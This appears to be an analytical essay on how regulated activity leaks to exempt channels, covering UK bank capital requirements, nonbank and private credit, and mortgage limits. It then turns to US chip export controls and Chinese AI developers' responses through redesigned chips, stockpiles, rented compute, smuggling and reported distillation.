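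The apparent effect of a bank's capital minimum on its lending seems unlikely to come from bad loans, which could lead both the regulator to raise the minimum and the bank to lend less. The FSA's reviews concentrated on management, systems and reporting, and Aiyar and colleagues found that a bank's recent loan losses explained almost none of the changes in its minimum. They also accounted for changes in demand for loans, using employment growth in the sectors each bank lent to.

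When a bank's minimum capital requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by between 5.7 and 8 percentage points over about a year. Three other UK studies, with different data and methods, found falls of 5% to 7%. These falls are close to what we would expect if banks raised no new equity. A bank whose minimum rose from 10.8% to 11.8% would have to shrink by 8.5% to keep the same equity and the same proportion of it to spare. Aiyar and colleagues found no sign that banks raised more capital in response.

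Many of these banks held more equity than the minimum and still cut their lending when the minimum rose. Those with larger cushions seem to have cut more, probably because banks that find it hard to raise equity keep more of it in reserve. A cap can therefore affect firms that are not at the limit, so a study of only those at the limit would underestimate both the cap's effect and the amount of activity that could move elsewhere.

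The foreign branches lent more as the regulated banks lent less. For every 1% that regulated banks in its sectors cut, the average branch increased its lending by about 3%. But the average branch lent £630 million, while the average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion. After adjusting for the size and number of lenders, the offset share is

3.0 × (£0.63 billion / £9.5 billion) × (173 / 104) = 0.33

Branches therefore replaced about a third of the lost lending. Other regulated banks did not noticeably increase their lending, perhaps because their own minimums were usually above 8% and the branches could undercut them.

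The figure applies only to lending to companies outside the financial sector. Aiyar and colleagues left out household loans, partly because 15 banks made more than 99% of them. Few competitors were outside the rule, so the offset share for mortgages could have been much lower. For company loans, the estimate of a third is more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out loans from banks with no UK office and money companies raised by selling bonds or shares.

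The fall in lending at regulated banks may also be larger than a general rule would cause. A bank whose minimum rises alone competes with banks whose costs have not changed, so it loses customers it might keep if every bank faced the same increase. Jose Berrospide and Rochelle Edge estimated a much smaller effect for a US reform that applied to all banks. They found that a one-point increase in requirements reduced the growth of banks' business lending by 1.4 percentage points.

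### Which channels carried the lending

A foreign bank can own both a UK subsidiary and a UK branch. When the FSA raised the subsidiary's minimum capital requirement, the bank could record new loans at the branch instead. This is migration, but if an unrelated branch wins the customer, the shift is reallocation. The later paper *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues, 2014) matched branches and subsidiaries to their parent companies to tell the two apart.

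If every regulated bank's minimum capital requirement rose by one percentage point, the lower estimate is that these banks would cut lending by 5.7%, or about £60.6 billion.

| Who replaces the lending | Form of displacement | Extra lending | Share of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches with no UK subsidiary | Reallocation | £13.4 billion | 22.1% |
| Branches, for their own group's subsidiary | Migration | £7.8 billion | 12.9% |
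| The same branches, for other banks | Reallocation | £4.9 billion | 8.1% |
| Total | | £26.1 billion | 43.1% |

Most of the displacement was therefore reallocation, but mainly because few groups had both a branch and a subsidiary. Groups that had both may have kept almost all of the lending. The paper's averages imply that the 16 subsidiaries with a sister branch would cut lending by about £8.0 billion if they responded like other banks, while the 21 sister branches would add £7.8 billion. This comparison is rough and rests on few banks, but the result is plausible because the group already knew the borrower. It also learned of the new requirement before any competitor did, because the FSA did not publish these minimums.

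The 43% total could be too high or too low. If regulated banks cut their lending by 8% instead of 5.7%, the same £26.1 billion from branches would be 31% of the cut. But the calculation may also understate how strongly branches respond to unrelated banks. The researchers rescaled changes in those banks' average minimum to vary as much as changes at a single subsidiary, then treated the result as the response to a full one-point rise. Averages over many banks usually vary less than figures for one bank, so the response to a full point could be larger.

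Some of the displacement may also outlast the rule that caused it. Sister branches lent more when the subsidiary's minimum went up, but did not clearly lend less when it came down. If a government tightened a cap during a boom and relaxed it later, the business might not come back. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only 21 branches and did not hold up when the researchers divided the data further.

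Aiyar and colleagues found no sign that companies replaced bank loans by selling bonds or shares. Many could not easily have done so, because banks will lend to small companies they know well, while bond buyers want large issuers with public accounts. The test compared sectors rather than individual companies, so it could have missed a modest response by the largest ones. The result also comes from calm years. During the 2007–2009 crisis, when many banks were cutting back at once, large US companies did replace bank loans with bonds.

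Regulators could make every foreign bank choose between a branch and a subsidiary. That would close the route within banking groups, but it would leave unrelated branches, which accounted for more of the leak, free to compete. A stronger remedy is reciprocity, in which each branch's home regulator matches the host country's increase. The international Basel III rules provide for this with one kind of capital requirement, but only for the first 2.5 percentage points. If a country raised that requirement by 5 points, foreign branches could still have a 2.5-point advantage.

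The displaced loans were probably not much more dangerous than the ones they replaced. Most branches belonged to banks with a minimum capital requirement of 8%, which allows leverage of up to 12.5:1, while a minimum of 11% allows about 9:1. If danger rises in proportion to leverage, each displaced pound of lending was about 1.4 times as dangerous. With an offset share of 43%, the displaced loans bring back 0.43 × 1.4 = 0.6 of the harm the cap removes, so the cap still reduces total harm. The remaining risk still matters to the host country. When Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank that collected British savings through a UK branch, failed in 2008, the British authorities had to step in to repay its customers.

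A capital requirement can also help even when lending moves elsewhere, because the regulated bank has more equity for each pound it has lent. Ester Faia, an economist who commented on the later paper, objected to judging such rules by how much they slow lending, since growth in safe loans is not necessarily a problem. A 43% offset in lending therefore doesn't mean the rule lost 43% of its benefit.

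### US loans that left the banks

In the UK the loans moved to other banks, but in the United States many company loans have moved to investors that are not banks. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, studied syndicated loans, which are large loans that several lenders share. They used banking regulators' register of who owns each share to follow the shares from 1993 to 2014 as lenders sold them.

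Nonbanks' share of syndicated term loans, which pay the borrower a fixed sum at the start, rose from about 20% in 1993 to about 70% in 2014. The largest group of nonbank buyers was collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), funds that buy many company loans and pay for them by selling bonds. Nonbanks bought almost no credit lines, which let a company borrow when it needs to, because the lender must have cash ready at any time.

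Irani and colleagues tested whether capital rules contributed by comparing banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year. Suppose four banks share a loan to a retailer. If the retailer's sales collapse, all four have a reason to sell their shares of the loan. If only the bank that is short of capital sells, the capital rule is a more likely explanation than the retailer's troubles.

Banks with less capital sold more often, but the difference was small. Banks reduced 37% of their holdings in an average year, and a capital ratio one percentage point lower raised the chance of a sale by about 0.16 percentage points. For loans that examiners had criticised, which usually need more capital, the increase was 0.5 percentage points.

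In 2012, US regulators published a version of Basel III that was unexpectedly stricter than the international agreement on some assets, especially the rights to collect mortgage payments for a fee. This allowed a cleaner test, because banks that owned many of these rights now needed more capital for reasons that had little to do with their company loans. In the next quarter, they were 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points more likely than other banks to sell part of a given company loan, a substantial effect given that the average chance in that quarter was only 2.5%. Nonbanks also increased their holdings most in loans whose banks the new rule had hit hardest.

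These results are good evidence that capital rules push loans out of banks, but the rules cannot explain most of the nonbanks' growth. Across loans, when banks' average capital ratio was 2.1 percentage points lower, the nonbank share tended to be 3.25 points higher. At that rate, bank capital ratios would have had to fall by about 32 points to account for the rise in the nonbank share from 20% to 70%. Nonbanks also gained share fastest between 2002 and 2006, before the stricter rules that followed the financial crisis. Irani and colleagues describe capital regulation as a partial explanation, alongside better technology and nonbanks' skill in assessing some loans.

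We cannot calculate an offset share from these data. When US banks sold their whole share of a term loan to a single buyer, the buyer was a nonbank in about 70% of cases and another bank in about 30%. A sale only changes who owns an existing loan, and the borrower still owes the same amount, so the offset for each sold loan is 100%, not 70%. The capital rule may also have stopped banks from making some new loans. The full offset share depends on how many of those loans nonbanks made instead, which cannot be measured from sales.

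### What happened to those loans in 2008

Nonbanks cannot offer insured deposits and usually cannot borrow from the central bank in an emergency. Some depend on investors or lenders who can ask for their money back quickly. Irani and colleagues examined whether loans outstanding at the end of 2006 did worse in the crisis if they had more nonbank owners.

Borrowers with more nonbank funding lost more credit and did not replace it with other syndicated loans. The prices of their loans also fell further. A nonbank share one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between loans) was associated with an extra price fall equal to 19.2% of the average fall in 2008.

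The damage depended on how the nonbank raised its own money. It was worst for loans held by hedge funds and broker-dealers, whose funding could disappear quickly. Nonbanks with more stable funding bought some loans during the crisis, as did banks with plenty of capital, but not enough to prevent the fall. Companies and individuals who lent to New York brokers withdrew in 1929 much as nonbanks with less stable funding did in 2008. To judge how dangerous displaced lending is, a regulator should therefore ask who can demand repayment from the new lender.

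The comparison does not prove that nonbank ownership caused all of this, because nonbanks may have bought loans that were more exposed to a recession from the start. Irani and colleagues did not measure what borrowers gained in good years from cheaper or more plentiful credit, and they draw no conclusion about whether the growth of nonbank lending was harmful overall.

### Guidance on highly indebted companies

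In March 2013, US bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged lending, meaning loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. They warned that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax and similar charges raised concerns in most industries. This was softer than a cap, because a bank could exceed the figure if it was willing to explain why to its supervisor.

*Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2018), by Sooh Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos, found that large, closely supervised banks cut back only after regulators clarified the guidance in late 2014. Nonbanks then took on more of the lending. They did not appear to have laxer standards than the banks, but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for the new loans.

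If the funds that made these loans borrowed from banks to do so, part of the risk went back to the banks. Suppose a bank turns down a $100 million loan to a highly indebted company, and a fund makes the loan with $40 million of its own money and $60 million borrowed from the bank. The company still borrows $100 million. The bank now loses money only if the loan loses more than $40 million, so it is safer than if it had lent directly, but it is still exposed to a severe loss. Its leveraged loans are $100 million lower than if it had lent directly, but that figure leaves out the $60 million it lent to the fund.

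Two of the three agencies that issued the guidance, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew it in December 2025. If the guidance had been keeping business away from banks, some of that business should return. A return would be hard to attribute to the withdrawal alone, because investors' demand for these loans changes from year to year, and nonbanks now have customers and staff they did not have in 2013.

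### Private credit

Private credit is lending by investment funds directly to companies, usually medium-sized ones, with the funds holding the loans until repayment. The International Monetary Fund estimated it at more than $2 trillion worldwide in 2023, including money that investors had promised but funds had not yet lent. Borrowers now include builders of AI data centres.

Sergey Chernenko, Robert Ialenti and David Scharfstein linked this growth to bank rules in *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2025). They studied business development companies, US funds that lend to medium-sized firms. They argued that capital requirements make lending to such a fund more attractive to a bank than lending directly to the same firms.

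A simplified example shows why. Suppose a bank must have equity of 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If it lends $100 to a medium-sized firm, the loan has a weight of 100%, so the bank needs $10 of equity. Now suppose a fund makes the loan instead, using $50 from its investors and $50 borrowed from the bank. If the bank's loan is structured so that the fund's investors take the first losses, it can have a weight as low as 20%. At that weight, the bank needs only $1 of equity for its $50.

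The fund's lending fully replaces the bank's, so this looks like a way round the rule. But the fund's investors have put in $50, so $51 of equity now backs the firm's loan instead of $10. US law also limits these funds to $2 of debt for each $1 of equity, or leverage of 3:1, which is far below a bank's. This kind of private credit could therefore be safer than the bank lending it replaces, at least in how much equity is available to absorb losses.

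Other private credit funds may use more leverage, and investors may borrow to buy into them, so the example doesn't hold for the whole market. Some funds also let investors withdraw a limited amount each quarter, which makes them more exposed to a rush of withdrawals than funds that lock money in for years. Banks also remain exposed to some of the risk through their lending. US banks' loans to nonbank financial companies of all kinds passed $1 trillion in 2025.

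Nobody has separated the growth in private credit that bank rules caused from the growth that would have happened anyway. Private credit funds often decide faster than a group of banks, and pension funds and insurers were looking for higher returns during years of low interest rates. Calculating an offset share would require estimating how much banks would have lent to the same firms under the old rules.

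The FSB's 2025 report on nonbank leverage recommends that authorities aim to treat the same risk in the same way, whichever kind of institution takes it. That would remove some of the incentive to move risk from one kind to another. The principle is harder to apply than the US extension of margin rules from brokers to banks. Unlike a closed fund, a bank has insured depositors, so equal capital requirements would not necessarily give equal protection against the same danger.

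### Limits on home buyers

A loan-to-value limit caps the quantity of debt, whereas a capital requirement mainly makes lending more expensive for the bank. Janko Cizel and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule across many countries in *Effective Macroprudential Policy* (2019). Both reduced bank credit, and nonbank credit tended to rise afterwards, especially in advanced economies. Quantity limits reduced bank credit more, but also produced the stronger shift to nonbanks. This fits the migration condition, because borrowers who want much more than the limit allows will pay a lot for the difference, and advanced economies have more nonbank lenders. However, countries often tighten these rules during lending booms, when nonbank credit might have grown anyway.

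A case in China shows how home buyers can get round a down-payment limit. In 2013 several large cities raised the minimum down payment on second homes from 60% to 70% of the price, which added 200,000 renminbi to the down payment on a flat worth 2 million. In *Can Technology Undermine Macroprudential Regulation?* (2018), Fabio Braggion, Alberto Manconi and Haikun Zhu found that borrowing on Renrendai, an online platform where individuals lend to one another, rose in the affected cities compared with others.

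If a buyer borrowed the whole 200,000 online, she would owe as much as before, and the bank's records would show only a larger down payment. Repayment problems on the online loans also became more common after the change, but the lenders did not charge more or choose borrowers more carefully, apparently because they did not realise that a new group of borrowers had arrived, some of whom were already stretching to buy property. As with shadow margin loans in China, the lending outside the rule was riskier than the lending it covered. The platform's records do not show how much mortgage lending fell, so the share of that fall offset by online loans cannot be calculated.

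Nonbanks can also gain mortgage customers when a rule applies to banks rather than borrowers. Greg Buchak and colleagues found that nonbanks' share of new US home loans doubled between 2007 and 2015, and they attributed most of the rise to tighter regulation of banks.

A US rule that applied to almost all mortgage lenders, banks or not, seems to have moved much less risk-taking elsewhere. From 2014, lenders faced greater legal risk if they made certain home loans to borrowers whose total debt payments exceeded 43% of their income. Anthony DeFusco, Stephanie Johnson and John Mondragon studied the effect in *Regulating Household Leverage* (2020), concentrating on large loans because the rule exempted loans that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy.

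Interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, yet about 15% of the affected lending disappeared, and another 20% of borrowers took on less debt relative to their income. Many lenders evidently preferred to stop making such loans rather than charge a little more for the legal risk. Borrowers who were refused could not avoid the rule by going to a nonbank, because nonbanks faced the same risk. They could still have borrowed from family or taken out personal loans, which mortgage records would not show, so the evidence supports little leakage between mortgage lenders but does not rule out leakage elsewhere. The researchers also estimated that such a rule would have reduced defaults only slightly in the earlier housing crisis, so a cap can reduce borrowing without preventing many defaults.

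In 2015 Ireland's central bank limited the size of mortgages relative to both the home's price and the buyer's income. Viral Acharya and colleagues found in *The Anatomy of the Transmission of Macroprudential Policies* (2022) that banks reallocated mortgage lending from lower-income to higher-income borrowers, and from cities to the countryside. House price growth slowed where it had been fastest.

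The banks that had lost the most mortgage business also took more risk in their holdings of securities and their loans to companies. Home buyers had stayed within the limit, so researchers who looked only at households would have judged the Irish limits a success and missed the added risk at the banks.

### Why the offset shares differ

| Study | Rule | Uncapped channel | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
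| Aiyar and colleagues, first paper | UK bank capital requirements | Foreign branches | 33% of lending |
| Aiyar and colleagues, later paper | The same requirements | Foreign branches, related and unrelated | 43% of lending (31% if banks cut lending by 8%) |
| Irani and colleagues | US bank capital rules | Nonbank buyers of company loans | Cannot be computed |
| Kim, Plosser and Santos | US leveraged-lending guidance | Nonbank lenders | Cannot be computed |
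| Chernenko and colleagues | US bank capital rules | Private credit funds | Cannot be computed |
| Cizel and colleagues | Various rules across countries | Nonbank credit | No single figure |
| Braggion and colleagues | Chinese down-payment rule | Online loans between individuals | Cannot be computed |
| DeFusco and colleagues | US limit on payments relative to income | Loans outside the mortgage market | Not measured |
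| Acharya and colleagues | Irish mortgage limits | Banks' securities and company loans | Cannot be computed |
| Pelster | EU cap on retail leverage | More volatile shares at the same broker | About 17% of volatility |

Most of the differences come from which lenders are exempt. UK requirements exempted 173 branches that already lent to the same sectors, so those branches could expand without setting up a new business. The US mortgage rule exempted few lenders that could make the same large loans. A rule that applies to a loan regardless of who makes it gives competitors less room to expand than one that applies only to certain institutions.

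The exempt lender must also offer a loan the borrower can use. A company that loses a £10 million bank loan can get almost the same loan from a branch, and within a banking group even the loan officer may stay the same. This helps explain why sister branches may have replaced nearly all of a subsidiary's lost lending, while branches as a whole replaced a third to two fifths. An online loan is a poorer substitute for a mortgage because it is smaller, more expensive and due sooner. But a buyer can still use one to get around a loan-to-value limit, because she only has to borrow the missing part of her down payment.

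The UK studies measured the response over about a year and the US test of 2012 over a single quarter, which is long enough for existing lenders to expand but not for investors to build new ones. The estimates of a third to 43% therefore describe how far established competitors replaced lending within a year, and the share could be considerably higher after ten years. But over 10 or 20 years, technology, interest rates and investors' tastes also change, which makes it harder to tell which loans moved because of the rule.

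## Chip export controls as a test of limits on compute

No government has capped the compute that its own AI developers may use. The nearest equivalent is the US export controls that have restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips critical to military advantage.

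The limit clearly constrains Chinese buyers. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The H200 is not the newest chip from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Like the interest rates of China's shadow lenders, the price indicates what constrained buyers will pay to get around a limit. But the US limit is not the only influence on the price, because Beijing also restricts H200 imports and demand for AI chips has grown everywhere.

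### How the rules changed

The Bureau rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak arithmetic speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, has a TPP of 15,832. Like the US margin rules, the controls expanded as regulators discovered how people were avoiding them.

| Date | Change | The response it addressed |
|---|---|---|
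| October 2022 | Licences for chips that are both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips, and for chipmaking equipment | – |
| October 2023 | Limits based on arithmetic speed, including for Chinese companies' purchases abroad | Chips redesigned with slower links |
| December 2024 | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and on the memory that AI chips need | Chinese production of AI chips |
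| January 2025 | Chip factories must check who designed the chips they make | Chinese designs made in foreign factories |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, Nvidia's main chip for China | A second redesign |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of H200 sales | None: this loosened the rules |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent substantial compute to Chinese companies, and for chips sent to five more countries | Renting abroad, and diversion |

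Washington has reversed itself several times. It let H20 sales resume in the summer of 2025, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, it approved sales of the far more powerful H200. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials hoped controlled sales would slow China's efforts to replace American chips.

The US set fairly strict terms for H200 shipments to China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments could not exceed half the quantity that went to US customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff on the way. The US approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October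 2026. That was about 2% of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had not approved large imports. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong as a result, and CNA reported that several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Because both governments have been limiting these chips since early 2026, China's shortage of H200s is weak evidence of what the American rule would have done alone.

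### Chips redesigned to fit the limit

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on the speed of communication with other chips. Nvidia avoided the rule by reducing only the communication speed. Its A800 exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100 on which it was based. Nvidia made a similar cut to the H100 to produce the H800. Chinese developers could still buy chips with almost all of the original computing speed, but the chips communicated more slowly when thousands of them trained one model together.

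After the 2023 rule limited arithmetic speed itself, Nvidia introduced the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's TPP but more memory and faster access to it. The low TPP made the H20 poor for training, but it was good for inference because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Similarly, the European traders who bought more volatile shares after ESMA's cap stayed within the limit while increasing a risk it did not measure.

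Sales figures suggest how much of Nvidia's Chinese business the redesigned chips preserved. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in 2022 to $17.1 billion in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). But China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024. If China had kept its 2021 share, it would have spent about $34 billion in 2024, roughly twice what Nvidia's permitted products brought in. The comparison is crude because American companies were expanding so fast that China's share might have fallen anyway, the figures include chips for video games, and a dollar spent on an H20 bought much less training compute than one spent on an H100.

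Redesigned chips are still a major way for Chinese companies to get computing power under the export controls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's biggest internet companies, have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the rules. At list prices the order exceeds $35 billion, over three times the annualized value of licensed Hopper sales in the last reported quarter.

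### Stockpiles and Chinese chips

Chinese companies also bought chips ahead of each tightening. High-Flyer, the investment fund that founded the AI company DeepSeek, had acquired about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. In August 2023, two months before the A800 ban, the *Financial Times* reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. That November, Tencent told investors it had enough chips to develop at least two more generations of its main model. Stockpiles delay the effect of a limit, so comparing Chinese and American models in 2024 mostly tested the loose 2022 rule and the chips companies had bought under it.

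Making chips domestically is a more lasting response to the controls, but Chinese factories cannot yet make many. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. McGuire favours strict controls, and forecasts of Chinese manufacturing have been wrong before. But there is some reason to expect low output, because the controls restrict the equipment needed to make substitute chips as well as the original chips.

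Some of the supposedly domestic supply also came from abroad. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, had produced more than two million dies for Huawei's processors. At two dies per chip, that is enough for about a million of Huawei's best chips, or five years of production at Kessler's figure. The factory rule of January 2025 was a response to TSMC's production for Huawei.

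Chinese chips have so far worked better for inference than for training. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Chinese officials have reportedly asked companies to keep the limited H200 supply for training and to use Chinese processors for inference.

The Hong Kong stockpile suggests that this form of displacement may be hard to reverse. When the United States reopened the capped channel, Beijing protected the domestic industry that had grown while the channel was closed. UK regulators may have seen a milder version of this. Foreign bank branches lent more when a sister company's capital requirement rose, but did not clearly lend less when it fell. Tao (2026), in the *Global Times* article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*,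 quoted Chinese analysts who thought tighter US controls could partly restrict access to advanced computing power, while demand for affordable AI services in China could speed up the move to domestic chips. *Global Times* is a state newspaper with an interest in promoting Chinese chips, but the prediction is plausible for inference.

### Computing in other countries

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. As US controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The 2023 rule forbade exports to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not state whether renting chips to such an entity counted as an export for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that providing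 computing capacity as a service was outside the export rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

This channel could be very large for a single customer. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. The chips are from the newer Blackwell generation, which Nvidia may not sell to China at all. If they are B200s, with a TPP of 36,000 each, they can do as much arithmetic as about 82,000 H200s. That is about eight times what several large Chinese companies each obtained through licensed imports.

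The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed Hopper sales at the latest quarterly rate would come to $9.6 billion a year, so the whole overseas channel may have been about five or six times as large. The forecast is a rough measure of that channel and could include lost sales to customers with no link to China, since the rule also requires licences for five whole countries.

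The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of compute, with the threshold set at a combined TPP of 12 million (about 758 H100s). The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and it does not cover data centres inside the United States. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His remark suggests that rented compute was important to Chinese companies and hard to replace. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains, so the rule's effect will not show before the spring of 2027.

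Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not reduce the company's revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent will go to someone else. In Frazzini and Heje Pedersen's model, a limit on some investors likewise changes who holds a fixed supply of shares. An export control can succeed even if the chips go to other users, because its purpose is to hold back particular ones, but a safety rule meant to reduce the world's total training compute could fail.

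Smuggling appears to be smaller than renting, though the estimates are very uncertain. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. That is about $2.4 billion a year through one country, equal to 14% of Nvidia's reported Chinese revenue in 2024. The Center for a New American Security estimated the worldwide total for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a central estimate of 140,000. US prosecutors announced a case in December 2025 over at least $160 million of exports and attempted exports, and another in March 2026 over about $2.5 billion of servers, only some of which they alleged had gone to China.

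### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs found a way to test a model for evidence that restricted chips were used to make it. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which a program sets at random before training. The pattern depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered traces of these starting values from published weights and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them.

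Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It identifies the kind of chip that set a model's starting values, and the same kind probably did the training. It cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke a rule, since a company could have rented them in Malaysia or Thailand when many lawyers thought that was legal.

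Unemployment Labs estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. If that is right, some of the strongest Chinese models of 2026 owed their quality partly to compute that the export controls were meant to withhold, which makes them weaker evidence that a developer can do without the best chips.

### DeepSeek and training with less compute

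DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that replaced compute with ingenuity. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to leading American models on many tests. According to the company's technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model that V3 matched or beat.

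The report described the methods in detail. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into many parts, only a few of which work on each piece of text. It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones, and compressed some of the data the model keeps in memory. It reserved part of each chip for managing communication, so that chips could exchange data while they kept calculating.

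DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 caused confusion in January 2025, when Nvidia's share price fell by 17% in a day. DeepSeek had stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it was based on an assumed rental rate for the chips, not their purchase price. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek has not confirmed these estimates. The company later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1, its model for step-by-step reasoning, at $294,000, which excludes the cost of V3 itself. The published figures therefore seem credible for single training runs but misleading as the cost of building a company that can carry them out.

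It is harder to say whether the controls caused this efficiency. The strongest evidence that they did is DeepSeek's work on communication between chips. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to satisfy the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote unusually low-level software to cope with slow links. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. A company that can't buy more advanced chips has more reason to economise than one that can.

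But every AI laboratory has a reason to economise, because compute is one of its largest costs and a cheaper method lets it train a better model on the same budget. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, and that V3 matched American models that were seven to ten months older. Amodei runs a competitor and favours the controls, but the figures mostly support his argument. Llama used all of its 405 billion weights for every piece of text, about 11 times as many as V3 used, and it also needed about 11 times as many chip-hours. The mixture of experts can therefore account for almost all of the difference in chip-hours, and Google researchers had published a large-scale version of that design in 2017, five years before the controls.

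The controls probably influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on more than how much efficiency they gained overall. A proper test would compare how fast Chinese and American laboratories improved before and after 2022, but the leading American laboratories no longer publish how much compute they use.

DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with many more chips can use them. In a race between two countries, shared methods do not help the side with fewer chips catch up. They would matter more under a safety cap. If a cap led one developer to find methods that need less compute, sharing them could reduce the compute everyone needs to reach dangerous capabilities.

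### Distillation from American models

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of another. The company that does it benefits from the compute used to train the model that wrote the answers, without having to own or rent that compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to make much smaller models markedly better at mathematics and programming.

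In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. Anthropic and OpenAI based these claims on their own monitoring, and both lose customers to cheaper Chinese models.

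How much these exchanges matter depends on how much data a developer needs. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text used in V3's main training run. Distilled text on that scale cannot replace the main run, but it can help with the shorter stage afterwards, when a model learns to reason or write programs. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to make a clear difference at that stage. By that standard, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be a large supply, while the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek would be a modest addition to work it could do itself.

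Distillation also depends on someone else being ahead, so it can help a company catch up with an existing model but offers little to one trying to build the best model in the world.

### What the limit achieved

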